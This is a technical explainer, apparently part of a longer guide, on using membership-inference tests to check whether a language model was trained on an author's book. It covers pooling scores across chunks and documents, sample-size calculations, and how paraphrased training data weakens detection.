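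Suppose that the scores of her 4,096-token excerpts have a variance of 0.0010, of which token noise accounts for 0.0002 (invented figures). Then w² is 0.0008. The variance from token noise is inversely proportional to excerpt length, so it would equal w² at about 1,000 tokens. Her excerpts are already four times that long, and the number inside Φ is 89% of its maximum. Doubling their length would raise it to 94%. She would gain more from a closer reference model or from comparison books more like hers. If token noise had instead made up most of the variance, longer excerpts would be the easiest improvement.

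Excerpts should be natural units, such as whole scenes, where possible. In Chen, Han and Miyao's experiments, texts cut off at a fixed length gave the weakest results, perhaps because the cut removed informative words. A text longer than the model's context window has to be scored in pieces. Banaei and colleagues used consecutive windows of 4,096 tokens to match how the model was trained.

Nobody has measured the effect of length on a whole novel in this way, and Banaei and colleagues scored nothing longer than 65,536 tokens. A novel varies more from chapter to chapter than a scientific paper does from page to page. Some of the difference between documents that the formula treats as fixed may therefore come from a single chapter, and scoring passages from throughout the book would average that part out. Genre and style affect every chapter, so their contribution would remain.

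## Pooling the parts of a long work

A 130,000-token novel is longer than many models can process at once. The Pythia models, for example, have a context window of 2,048 tokens. The tester therefore splits the book into chunks, scores each one, and combines the dozens or hundreds of scores. She can average them, or test whether the whole set differs from a set of scores for texts the model did not train on. The second approach has succeeded on collections of hundreds of documents where tests of single passages failed, but the gain is much smaller on a single work.

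### Testing a set of scores

Maini, Jia and colleagues reasoned in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) that a score only slightly better than guessing on one text can become reliable over many. Their method needs both the suspected texts and similar texts that the developer cannot have had, such as an author's unpublished drafts. They computed 52 scores for each text and fitted a linear model on half of the texts to find the weighting of the scores that best separated the two groups. They then applied the model to the other half and used a t-test to check whether the groups' averages differed by more than chance would explain.

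With 1,000 texts from each group, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile tested, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. It raised no false alarms when both groups came from held-out data. However, any p-value below 0.1 counted as a detection, and at that threshold an accurate test still flags one in ten collections that the model never trained on.

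In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to work on single documents as well. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Split the text into chunks that fit the context window. They used chunks of up to 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.
2. Compute ten scores for each chunk: its perplexity, its perplexity in lower case, a zlib score, and Min-K% with k at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60.
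3. Combine the ten scores into one number with a linear map, fitted beforehand on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members.
4. Do the same for an equal number of chunks from other known non-members.
5. Compare the two sets of numbers, with a Mann-Whitney test for a single document and a t-test for a collection.

The Mann-Whitney test sorts all the chunks from both sets by score and adds up the ranks of those from the tested document. Puerto and colleagues chose it for documents because these yielded fewer than 30 chunks, too few to rely on a t-test when the scores do not follow a normal distribution. For collections they computed

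$$t = \frac{\mu - \mu_0}{\sqrt{s^2 + s_0^2}}$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the collection's chunk scores, and μ₀ and s₀ are those of the non-members. The textbook version also multiplies by √K, where K is the number of chunks in each set. Leaving that out does not change how collections of equal size rank against each other, but a tester who wants a p-value has to put it back.

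Step 3 is a problem with a commercial model because nobody outside the company has 1,000 texts that are known for certain to be in the training data. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their linear model on half of the suspected texts.

### What pooling achieved

Puerto and colleagues used documents from the Pile's training part as members and held-out documents as non-members. These are their AUCs for Pythia 6.9B.

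| Text under test | arXiv papers | Hacker News threads | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| One paragraph-sized chunk | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| One whole document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| A collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |
| Average document length in tokens | 14,222 | 1,575 | 727 |

Testing single sentences gave no usable information, and testing a chunk gave very little. An appendix to the same paper reports 0.557 for arXiv chunks and 0.553 for Wikipedia chunks, so the second row is approximate. Testing a whole arXiv paper worked noticeably better because it has many chunks to pool. Wikipedia articles and threads from Hacker News, a technology forum, are often shorter than one 2,048-token chunk, so testing the whole document added little.

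A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows where the collection figures come from. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, pooling n of them multiplies the number inside Φ by √n. An AUC of 0.528 corresponds to 0.070 inside Φ. Pooling 500 scores multiplies this by √500 to give 1.57, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.73 for Hacker News and 0.90 for Wikipedia. These are close to the measured values, as we would expect if each document contributed one independent score. The arXiv collection held about 7 million tokens, as much text as 55 novels.

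By the same calculation, pooling fails when the chunk scores are no better than chance, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Puerto and colleagues put the minimum chunk AUC for pooling to work at about 0.51. At that level, their collections reached AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and at 0.53 they reached between 0.6 and 0.9. Pooling also needs enough chunks. In one case the chunk scores were good enough, but the test failed because the documents had only three chunks each.

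The method did worse on most other parts of the Pile. With 500 documents, the AUC was 0.551 for court opinions, 0.55 for general web pages and 0.497 for computer code. On the smaller Pythia 2.8B model, the AUC fell to 0.718 for arXiv collections and 0.523 for single papers. Puerto and colleagues left out the Pile's book collections because these had too few held-out books, so the experiment does not show how the method performs on novels.

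Even the successful results are less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, enough for 48 separate collections of 100, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections each from the training papers and the held-out papers. Because these collections reuse the same papers, an accidental difference between the two groups can look like an effect of training. The Hacker News figure of 0.709 has a standard deviation of 0.34 over five runs, so at least one run did no better than chance.

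Fine-tuned models were much easier to test. After Pythia 2.8B was trained for four extra passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, the chunk AUC was only 0.577, but 100 articles were enough for a collection AUC above 0.9. For another model, fine-tuned on exam-style questions, sets of 20 questions gave a collection AUC of 0.993.

### Does an average hide the evidence?

The window-based attack on fine-tuned models, described in the previous section, counts votes because a few extreme tokens can dominate an average. For windows of w tokens, its score is

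$$T(w) = \frac{\text{number of windows where } LL_{\text{tested}} > LL_{\text{reference}}}{\text{number of windows}}$$

The attack averages T(w) over several window sizes. Suppose nine windows each score 0.01 in favour of membership and one scores 0.5 against it. The average is −0.041, which points against membership, but the vote is nine to one in favour.

Chen and colleagues based this design on a comparison of 10,000 members with 10,000 non-members. Fine-tuning had improved prediction by 0.393 nats per token for members and 0.331 for non-members, so the average contained some evidence of membership. The largest improvements, on specialist vocabulary, were about equally common in both groups. The clearest difference was among the tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, where prediction worsened less for members than for non-members. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model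 had to lower some probabilities to raise those of specialist terms, and that training on a text limited this effect on its tokens.

They also checked whether the extreme tokens cluster, as they would if the model had memorised whole passages, and found them scattered almost exactly as expected by chance. Detection therefore probably improved because the method ignores the size of outliers and smooths over a few tokens at a time, not because it finds memorised passages.

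It is uncertain whether this carries over to pretraining, because the model there may see a text only once and the tester has no copy of the model from just before it trained on the text. Two results suggest that a plain average loses information there too. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues raised the AUC for single documents from 0.767 to 0.816 by combining the reference ratio with Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens. When Puerto and colleagues replaced the t-test with the rank-based Mann-Whitney test on collections, the AUC rose for eight of ten sources, though usually by less than the variation between runs.

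Ranks and votes have an advantage over averages when a book is famous. If its opening page is widely copied online, that page may score extremely high whether or not the book was in the training data. That one score can raise the average for the whole book, but in a ranking the page counts as one high-ranked chunk among many.

Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, replaced the average with a classifier that uses the full distribution of token scores. They tested OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data, on books from Project Gutenberg and papers from arXiv. For each type, they used 1,000 documents that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not. They adjusted the model's probability for each token for how common the token is and for how confident the model was in its top choice. They sorted each document's values into 1,000 bins and trained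 a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on the resulting histograms. It reached an AUC of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers, while averaging ordinary scores over 40 passages per document gave at most 0.56 and 0.57.

According to a footnote added later to the paper, differences between the two groups of texts may explain the results, so they are weaker evidence against averaging than they look. The design makes that explanation likely. Dividing by a token's frequency puts information about vocabulary into the histogram, and the improvement came from that adjustment. Without it, the same classifier scored 0.566 on books. A larger model should also have memorised more, yet the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave almost the same AUC. On the same Gutenberg books, a classifier with no access to any model did far better than this attack.

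### Thirteen pairs or eighty-seven

Banaei and colleagues could measure pooling without these doubts, because a coin flip had decided which document in each matched pair went into the training data. They asked how many pairs a tester needs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The standard formula is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

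where d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false alarms and the 0.842 to the 80% detection rate. With the near-perfect reference model, d was 0.71 and 13 pairs were enough. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test detected training in 81% of draws. With the same training run in a different data order as the reference, they needed 14 pairs. With the released model from before that training stage, d fell to 0.27 and they needed 87.

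A false alarm rate of one in twenty is high for an accusation. Replacing 1.645 with 3.09 lowers it to one in a thousand. By the same formula, the tester then needs about 31 pairs with the best reference and about 210 with the weak one.

| Documents pooled on each side | AUC, near-perfect reference | AUC, model from before the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.771 |
| 20 | 0.990 | not reported |

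All of this assumes that the non-members come from the same field as the suspected texts. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had trained on, and the test declared the papers members in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, so unseen papers had gained 0.042 nats per token, while unseen posts had gained only 0.007. The gap of 0.035 is larger than the 0.022 that a document gains from being in the training data.

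Pooling makes this kind of error worse. Random noise shrinks as the tester adds documents, but a difference between fields does not, so the wrong answer looks more certain. A tester who compared crime novels with literary essays could get a tiny p-value and make a false accusation.

### Would a limit on prompt length protect long documents?

In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PETAL, an attack that needs only generated text. At each position, PETAL gives the model all the preceding text, asks for one more token and measures how close in meaning it is to the real one. It then converts this similarity into an estimated probability, using a formula derived from a second, open model. Detection, measured by AUC, generally improved as texts grew from 64 to 256 words, both for PETAL and for the other attacks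 compared. He, Li and colleagues inferred that a company could reduce leakage by limiting the length of prompts, but they did not test this defence.

A limit on prompt length does not limit how much text a tester can score in total. Puerto and colleagues pooled chunks because Pythia accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time. For PETAL, shorter prompts also save money, because the attack resubmits the growing text at every step. Testing n tokens in one piece therefore takes about n²/2 input tokens. A 256-token passage takes about 32,600 input tokens in one piece and about 8,100 in four. He and colleagues put the price of testing a 128-token passage on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct at $0.003. At that rate, the novelist could test her whole book in about 1,000 passages for roughly $3.

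Splitting a text weakens the test, because the model predicts the first tokens of each chunk with little context. A very low limit on input length might therefore prevent these tests. Sentences of about 43 tokens gave AUCs of almost exactly 0.5, and Puerto and colleagues could not build a working test by pooling them. But a limit of a few dozen tokens would also stop customers from pasting in an email. A company that wants to prevent these tests would do better to withhold token probabilities and limit the number of queries.

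### An archive and a single book

A newspaper or academic publisher is in the best position to use pooling. It has thousands of documents, many alike, and publishes new ones every day, so it can compare articles from just before a model's training cutoff with articles from just after. The two sets should have the same mix of subjects and formats, and should exclude agency stories that other websites also carried. Puerto and colleagues suggest using material that a publisher filtered out of its collection as non-members, and found that the size of the non-member set did not affect accuracy. Rejected material may differ in quality from published material, however, so it needs the same blind check as any other comparison set. The publisher can also split its post-cutoff articles into two groups and run the whole test on them. A positive result there means that the procedure is faulty.

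The developer may have trained on only part of an archive. If it used half, the average effect halves and the tester needs roughly four times as many documents, or about 50 pairs instead of 13. A positive result does not show which articles the developer used.

If the model returns only text, the available tests are weaker. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI models on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. In each question, the model tries to pick out a real passage from paraphrases of it. The AUC for whole books was 0.82 on GPT-4o, while two smaller or older models showed no clear recognition. With so few books, the margin of error is wide.

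In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model was fine-tuned on a particular collection of questions and answers. They train two groups of reference models, one with the collection and one without, and check which group's answers the suspect model's answers resemble more. They compare against both groups because counting near-copies alone is misleading. In one category of a public question set, 168 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2,136 answers closely matched the set's answers before any fine-tuning, and 869 did after it was fine-tuned on the set. The method stayed accurate when they rephrased the suspect model's answers, but not when the suspect model had trained on less than half of the collection.

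The novelist has far less text to test, about 64 chunks of 2,048 tokens. If each chunk had an AUC of 0.528, as for arXiv papers, and the chunks were independent, pooling them would give an AUC of about 0.71. At a chunk AUC of 0.51, pooling would give 0.58. But her chunks are not independent, because they share an author, a genre and a cast of characters. Thirteen chapters of her novel therefore can't be treated as thirteen independent documents, and adding more chapters would not cancel out the effects of what they share.

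Maini and colleagues propose unpublished drafts as her non-members. A late draft is a poor choice because it contains most of the published sentences, so training on the book would raise its score too. Discarded chapters are better. But they are probably rougher than the finished text, and rough prose may be harder for a model to predict whether or not it trained on the book.

The novelist would do better to join other authors. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs of texts with their weaker reference. A group could match that number with 87 novels, each paired with a similar novel that the developer could not have used. The figure comes from scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, so novels may need more pairs. A positive result would support the claim that the developer trained on books from the group, but it would not show that the novelist's own book was one of them.

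## What happens when the model was trained on a paraphrase

A developer may have paraphrased the novelist's book and trained the model on the paraphrase. If she scores her original text, much of the evidence is missing, because training raises the probabilities of particular words in particular contexts and a paraphrase changes both. How much evidence remains depends on how heavily the model trained on the paraphrase and how much of her wording the paraphrase kept. In the main experiment on this question, the reference ratio detected 86% of the paraphrased documents after one kind of fine-tuning and only 6% after another.

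### Why the original wording gains so little

Suppose a sentence in the novel reads "Marta locked the ferry office at dusk and dropped the key into the harbour." The developer's version reads "As night fell, Marta closed up the ferry office and threw its key in the water." Training on the second sentence teaches the model to predict "fell" after "As night" and "water" after "threw its key in the", neither of which is in the original. When the novelist tests the model on her own sentence, it predicts each word from the words before it in her version, and it has never trained on most of those sequences.

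The table gives invented probabilities for five words of the original sentence.

| Word of the original | Before training | After training on the original | After training on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| ferry | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| office | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| dusk | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| harbour | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.036 |

Training on the original raises the log-likelihood of these words by an average of 0.48 nats. Training on the paraphrase raises it by 0.11, and all of that gain comes from "ferry office", which both versions share. The probability of "harbour" falls slightly because the model now assigns more probability to "water" in a similar position. Real gains are far smaller. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure to the exact text added an average of 0.022 nats per token.

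In the two-part model of a document's score, a paraphrase shrinks m, the average effect of training, and leaves the differences between documents as they were. If a fraction f of the effect survives, the number inside Φ falls to that same fraction of its old value:

$$AUC_{\text{paraphrase}} \approx \Phi\left(f \cdot \Phi^{-1}(AUC_{\text{original}})\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts an AUC back into the number Φ was applied to. The best reference model in the OLMo 2 experiment gave an AUC of 0.767, and Φ⁻¹(0.767) is 0.73. If a third of the effect remained, the AUC would be about 0.60, and if a tenth remained, it would be about 0.53.

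Scoring more of the book does not make up for the weaker effect, because the ceiling on the AUC falls too. In the earlier invented example, the ceiling drops from 0.76 to 0.59 if a third of the effect survives. Pooling many works still helps, but the number needed grows with 1/f², where f is the fraction of the effect that survives, so that example would need nine times as many.

### Fine-tuning on paraphrased text

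The clearest measurements come from Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), who examined in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* whether a membership test could serve as evidence against a developer that had reworded its data. They fine-tuned one set of copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on original documents and another set on paraphrases. The documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles, general web pages, Hacker News threads and medical papers from PubMed. They then ran all the tests on the original documents, as the novelist would.

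Their paraphrasing system, SAGE, used a large language model to reword each document's prose but left headings, citations, code and similar material unchanged. The reworded prose still shared 19% to 38% of its surface wording with the original, by an average of three overlap measures. A stricter version, SAGE-R, also dropped the unchanged material and blanked out names, numbers and dates. They repeated everything with paraphrases from three different language models and averaged the results, which were similar.

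Eight of their tests query the model. Five are the loss score, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and the reference ratio. Another compares a text's score with that of the same text in lower case, and the last two, ReCall and CON-ReCall, measure how the score changes when other text comes first. A word-counting classifier, used as a control, scored an AUC between 0.498 and 0.528, which is close to chance, so the members and non-members were a fair match. The eight tests were also at chance before any fine-tuning.

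Each model was trained for three passes over the data, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA, a widely used method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, which usually leads to less memorisation. The table averages the results over the five datasets. "Caught" is the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate.

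| Fine-tuning | Training text | Average AUC of eight tests | Average caught | AUC of reference ratio | Caught by reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Original | 0.68 | 5% | 0.88 | 17% |
| LoRA | Paraphrase | 0.58 | 2% | 0.71 | 6% |
| LoRA | Paraphrase without facts or structure | 0.53 | 1% | 0.60 | 2% |
| Full | Original | 0.96 | 95% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Full | Paraphrase | 0.83 | 32% | 0.98 | 86% |
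| Full | Paraphrase without facts or structure | 0.68 | 9% | 0.85 | 38% |

With LoRA training, the signal was modest even for the original texts, and paraphrasing removed most of it. For arXiv papers, the reference ratio identified 20% of members when the model had trained on the originals, 7.7% when it had trained on paraphrases, and 1.3% when it had trained on the stricter rewrites. Guessing would identify 1%.

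By contrast, after full fine-tuning the average test lost two thirds of its detections, but the reference ratio still caught 75% to 97% of members, depending on the dataset. Ertan and colleagues put the remaining AUC at 0.7 to 0.8 in their discussion, but their detailed results show an average of 0.79 to 0.86 after ordinary paraphrasing and 0.63 to 0.73 after stricter paraphrasing. The results ranked in the same order on a second model, Pythia 6.9B, where the reference ratio caught 62% of members after full fine-tuning on paraphrases and 21% after stricter paraphrasing.

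Inverting the formula for f gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect remained. For the reference ratio under LoRA, the number inside Φ was 34% to 52% of its original value after paraphrasing, and 13% to 34% after the stricter rewriting. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that paraphrasing changed only the size of the effect. Full fine-tuning has such a large effect on each document that even a fraction of it can be distinguished from the differences between documents.

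The reference ratio could probably have been stronger in this experiment, because the reference model, OpenLLaMA-7B, is unrelated to the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues, who devised the window-based test, call the original model before fine-tuning the most principled reference, since comparing the two shows what fine-tuning added. A tester who can download the original model might recover more than the table shows.

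### Missed members and false accusations

Ertan and colleagues conclude that the signal that survives paraphrasing is too unstable for a fixed threshold, since rewording shifts the scores. The shift matters less if the tester sets her threshold from non-members scored on the same model. Rewording the members' text lowers their scores but doesn't by itself push non-members above the threshold, so the main effect is that the test misses members.

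A flag is weaker evidence when the test catches fewer members. Suppose 5% of the texts under test are members. Based on the LoRA figures for the reference ratio at a 1% false positive rate, 48% of flags would be correct if the model had trained on the originals, and 23% if it had trained on paraphrases. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the reference ratio misses 94% of the paraphrased documents.

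### What survives besides the wording

Names, numbers and dates usually stay the same in a paraphrase, so they might leave a detectable trace of the original. To measure how much these details contribute to detection, Ertan and colleagues deleted them from the original documents without rewording anything, then used full fine-tuning on the result. The average test caught 76% of members, compared with 95% for the untouched originals and 32% for paraphrases that kept the details. Changing the wording therefore reduced detection far more than removing the details did.

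Detection depended more on facts for Wikipedia articles, which are dense with names and dates, than for PubMed papers. With only the facts deleted, the tests detected 50% of the Wikipedia articles and 88% of the PubMed papers.

The stricter paraphrasing also dropped the headings, citations and code that SAGE had copied word for word, so the gap between ordinary and stricter paraphrasing, 32% against 9%, does not isolate the effect of facts. Some of the trace that survived ordinary paraphrasing presumably came from this copied material, but the experiment cannot show how much.

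A novel has few headings and no citations, so a paraphrase of it would keep less of the exact text. But a novel repeats the names of its characters and places hundreds of times, and an invented name is rarer than anything in a typical Wikipedia article. Nobody has run the experiment on novels, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

### Does the model still learn the content?

Ertan and colleagues also claim that the models kept the knowledge in the documents even when the tests stopped detecting the documents. If so, a developer could benefit from a book while leaving little evidence of having used it. To test the claim, they had a language model write 325 questions per dataset from the training documents. The models trained with LoRA answered the questions, and three other language models graded each answer three times on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the average score before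 fine-tuning and the change in points after each kind of training.

| Dataset | Score before fine-tuning | Change with originals | Change with paraphrases | Change with paraphrases without facts or structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 45.7 | +1.3 | +7.4 | +7.1 |
| Wikipedia | 46.6 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +2.4 |
| Web pages | 45.1 | +6.5 | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| PubMed | 53.9 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| Hacker News | 42.1 | +2.9 | +3.8 | −2.8 |
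| Average | 46.7 | +2.9 | +6.1 | +2.6 |

(The paper prints an average of 47.8 for the model without fine-tuning, but its five scores average 46.7.)

Paraphrases did better than originals on four of the five datasets, so there is no sign that rewording destroyed the content. Ertan and colleagues suggest that rewording may even have helped by keeping the model from fixating on one phrasing.

The differences are small, however. Fine-tuning on the originals added only 2.9 points, so the models had learned little that the questions could measure, and the results cannot show much about whether paraphrasing preserves that learning. The paper gives no margins of error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the average of 325 questions has a standard error of about 1.7, so a gap of two or three points on one dataset could easily be chance.

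On Hacker News, the stricter version scored 39.3, below the 42.1 of the model that had not trained on the data at all, although the paper's summary reports no loss of quality for either kind of paraphrase.

Another problem is that only some of the questions asked for facts or findings from a particular document. Others asked the model to recognise a topic or continue a passage in the right style, and a model could get better at this second kind by learning what arXiv papers are generally like. Similarly, a model could get better at crime fiction without learning the novelist's plot. A convincing test would ask about details that appear only in her book and compare the answers with those of a model trained on similar books but not hers.

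### Rewording only the most exposed texts

The idea of paraphrasing to defeat membership tests came from privacy research. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for protecting people whose medical, legal or other sensitive records a company uses for fine-tuning. Paraphrasing all the data reduced quality somewhat, so the method rewords only part of it. The model first trains for one pass on the unaltered texts. In later passes, a language model rewords the texts that the model being trained already predicts unusually well, since a membership test would flag these most easily. By default, the reworded texts keep half of their original wording.

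Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on 1,000 texts from each of six sources, then ran nine membership tests and a word-counting control. Without protection, the average AUC was 0.82 and the tests caught 36% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With SOFT, the figures fell to 0.54 and 2.9%. On arXiv papers, perplexity (lower means better prediction) was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT, so the model kept most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

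When Ertan and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found errors in the published code. It saved only a small part of the trained model, and the membership tests loaded the original model, which had not been trained on the texts. Any test would score near chance on such a model, with or without SOFT. They corrected the code, kept the original method of selecting and rewording texts, and ran it again.

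| Source of the result | Members caught without protection | Members caught with SOFT |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 36% | 2.9% |
| Ertan and colleagues, corrected code | 95% | 85% |

The two rows average slightly different sets of tests and sources, but that cannot explain the gap between 2.9% and 85%. In the corrected run, SOFT protected very few documents, and paraphrasing all the prose with SAGE hid far more.

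The coding errors do not explain everything. The faulty code also ran the tests of unprotected models on the untrained model, so Ertan and colleagues could not use it to reproduce the original paper's result for those models. That result, an AUC of 0.82, must have come from a model that had trained on the data, so it is unclear which code produced the published figures. In the corrected runs, unprotected members were also far easier to detect than in the original paper, so the training may have differed.

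The corrected result is more plausible, given the design. The model trains on every text once in its original wording before any rewording begins, and Zhang and colleagues themselves found that a single pass of full fine-tuning makes membership much easier to detect. Later passes repeat the original wording of every text the method did not select, and half the original wording of the texts it did select.

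Zhang and colleagues also considered a tester who knows that the developer used SOFT. On arXiv papers, a test that combines several scores caught 25.8% of members without SOFT and 3.3% with it. A tester who reworded the suspected texts with the same language model and imitated the selection method caught 14.9%. The paper describes this as close to random, but random guessing would catch 1%. If the figures are sound, the tester recovered more than half of the lost detections. The doubts about the other SOFT results apply here too.

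### Light edits and changes of format

Developers change texts in many smaller ways, for example by correcting errors or stripping out formatting. These light edits do little to hide that a model was trained on a text. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye inserted repeated copies of short sequences into the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and varied the wording between copies. The AUC was 0.90 when the copies were identical, 0.87 when four tokens differed from copy to copy, and 0.68 when 32 did. By the same backwards calculation as before, about 88% of the effect remained after four replacements and 37% after 32. The model seems to have put the sequence together from the pieces that the copies shared.

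This result is compatible with that of Duan and colleagues, who found that replacing a single token with a random one stopped the loss score from flagging any of the altered texts. They changed the text under test and left the training data alone. A model gives an out-of-place word a low probability whatever it was trained on, and this lowers the score directly. The mosaic experiment varied the training data instead, and a slightly different copy there still raises the probabilities of the words it shares with the text under test. A tester should therefore score the most natural and accurate version of a text she has, even if she suspects that the developer's copy contained errors.

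A change of file format can weaken the signal more than replacing a few words. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX source of some arXiv papers into the training data, then scored the text extracted from their PDFs. The effect was about a third as large as on the LaTeX. The sentences are largely the same in both versions, but the commands, equations and line breaks differ, and each difference changes the context from which the model predicts the next token.

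This matters for the novelist because her book exists in several forms. The developer may have used an e-book, a scan with recognition errors or a text file from a pirate site with different quotation marks and chapter breaks. If she scores only her publisher's manuscript, she may miss much of the signal. She can score the same passages in each plausible format, as long as she treats the comparison books the same way and allows for the extra chances of a false positive. With five formats and a 1% false positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 5%.

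The LaTeX result is also the best available guide to pretraining, because it comes from a real training stage in which the model saw each document once. A true paraphrase changes far more than the format, so less than a third of the effect would probably remain.

### Developers also rephrase text to improve training

A developer that trained on a paraphrase of the novelist's book may not have been trying to hide anything. Web text is often badly written, and a model can learn more from it after it is rewritten. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages in styles such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers, and trained on the rewritten pages together with the originals. This made pretraining on a noisy web dataset about three times faster.

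Large developers have since adopted the technique. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a public pretraining dataset released in December 2024, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, and language models generated 1.9 trillion of them (30%) from web documents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a large open model, that it rephrased knowledge-rich texts so that it could train the model on the same facts repeatedly in different words. Rephrasing is therefore an established part of pretraining, but these examples do not show how common it is at companies that publish little about their data, including the makers of the most widely used chatbots.

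How a paraphrase affects detection depends on whether the original is also in the training data. In *Rephrasing the Web* it is, so the original wording leaves its own trace, and the rephrased versions may strengthen it a little. If the data contains only the paraphrase, the novelist's test would give the same result whether or not the developer meant to conceal her book. A weak signal is therefore not evidence of the developer's motives, and it doesn't show that the developer left her book out.

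Training on several paraphrases of a book might affect a model more than training on one. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of exact copies grew almost in proportion to their number. If each paraphrase had a tenth of the effect of an exact copy, and these effects added up, ten different paraphrases would have about the same effect as one exact copy. Nobody has tested whether the effects of paraphrases add up this way in pretraining.

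### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all the direct evidence on paraphrased training data comes from fine-tuning small models, usually for several passes over a small set of texts, which makes detection easier. After three passes of full fine-tuning on the originals, the reference ratio detected every member, so the signal was very strong before any paraphrasing. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the same test with a near-perfect reference model detected only 3.8% of members after a single exposure to the exact text, so a paraphrase would have had little signal to weaken.

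If a developer paraphrased a single book and used it once in pretraining, a test on the original wording is therefore unlikely to do noticeably better than guessing. Pooling results across many texts can compensate in principle, but the number needed rises quickly. With the weaker OLMo 2 reference model, the test would need about 780 pairs of texts instead of 87 if paraphrasing left a third of the effect, and about 8,700 if it left a tenth.

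## Testing for a paraphrased copy

If the developer trained on a paraphrase, the novelist does not have the text used in training. She can try to recreate it by having another language model rewrite her book in different styles, then run an ordinary membership test on the rewritten versions. She can also ask the tested model about the book's contents. Researchers have tried both approaches on models whose training data they knew. Rewriting recovers part of the signal, but testing many versions makes it more likely that she will find a difference by luck. Questions about content can work even when every sentence has changed, but a correct answer does not show where the model learned it.

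### Recreating the rewriting

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, propose Synthesis Data Reversion, which searches for an instruction that turns the originals into something close to the developer's versions. The instruction only has to produce texts on which an ordinary attack can again separate members from non-members, so it doesn't have to match the developer's own.

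The tester needs the original texts, held-out texts that the developer cannot have used, the tested model's token probabilities, and a second language model, here called the helper, to do the rewriting. Because there is no limit to the possible rewriting instructions, the method first looks for a general style and then fills in the details. The styles come from a linguistic classification of 23 kinds of writing, including news reports, recipes, interviews, sermons and lyrics. With the default settings, the search runs as follows.

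1. For each style, the helper rewrites ten of the originals and condenses their new first sentences into a template. The template for storytelling begins "Once upon a time".
2. The helper fits the first sentences of five originals to each template. The tested model continues each of these openings, and the tester measures how confident it is. The five styles with the highest confidence go forward.
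3. The helper rewrites all the suspect and held-out texts in each of the five styles. The tester runs an ordinary attack, such as the loss score, and keeps the style that best separates the two groups.
4. The helper rewrites five originals in that style, and the tested model continues the first sentence of each. The helper compares its own versions with these continuations and suggests changes to the instruction, such as asking for more vivid imagery.
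5. The helper rewrites both groups with the new instruction, and the tester runs the attack again. She keeps the new instruction only if it separates the groups better. Steps 4 and 5 run up to ten times.

The confidence in step 2 is

$$C = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}$$

where C is the confidence for one style, n is the number of openings and q_k is the score of opening k. To get q_k, the tester notes the probability of the model's most probable next token at every position of the continuation and averages these probabilities. A model that trained on lyrical rewrites should be surer how a lyrical opening continues. However, any model is fairly sure how a formulaic style continues, and the method does not compare the result with a reference model.

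Both groups have to be rewritten in the same way. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 models paraphrase texts, then tried to tell the paraphrases from the originals without using the tested model. A word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.762 and a small neural network reached 0.990, because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" are much more common in the paraphrases. If the novelist compared rewritten chapters of her book with untouched chapters of other books, she would mostly be detecting the helper's style.

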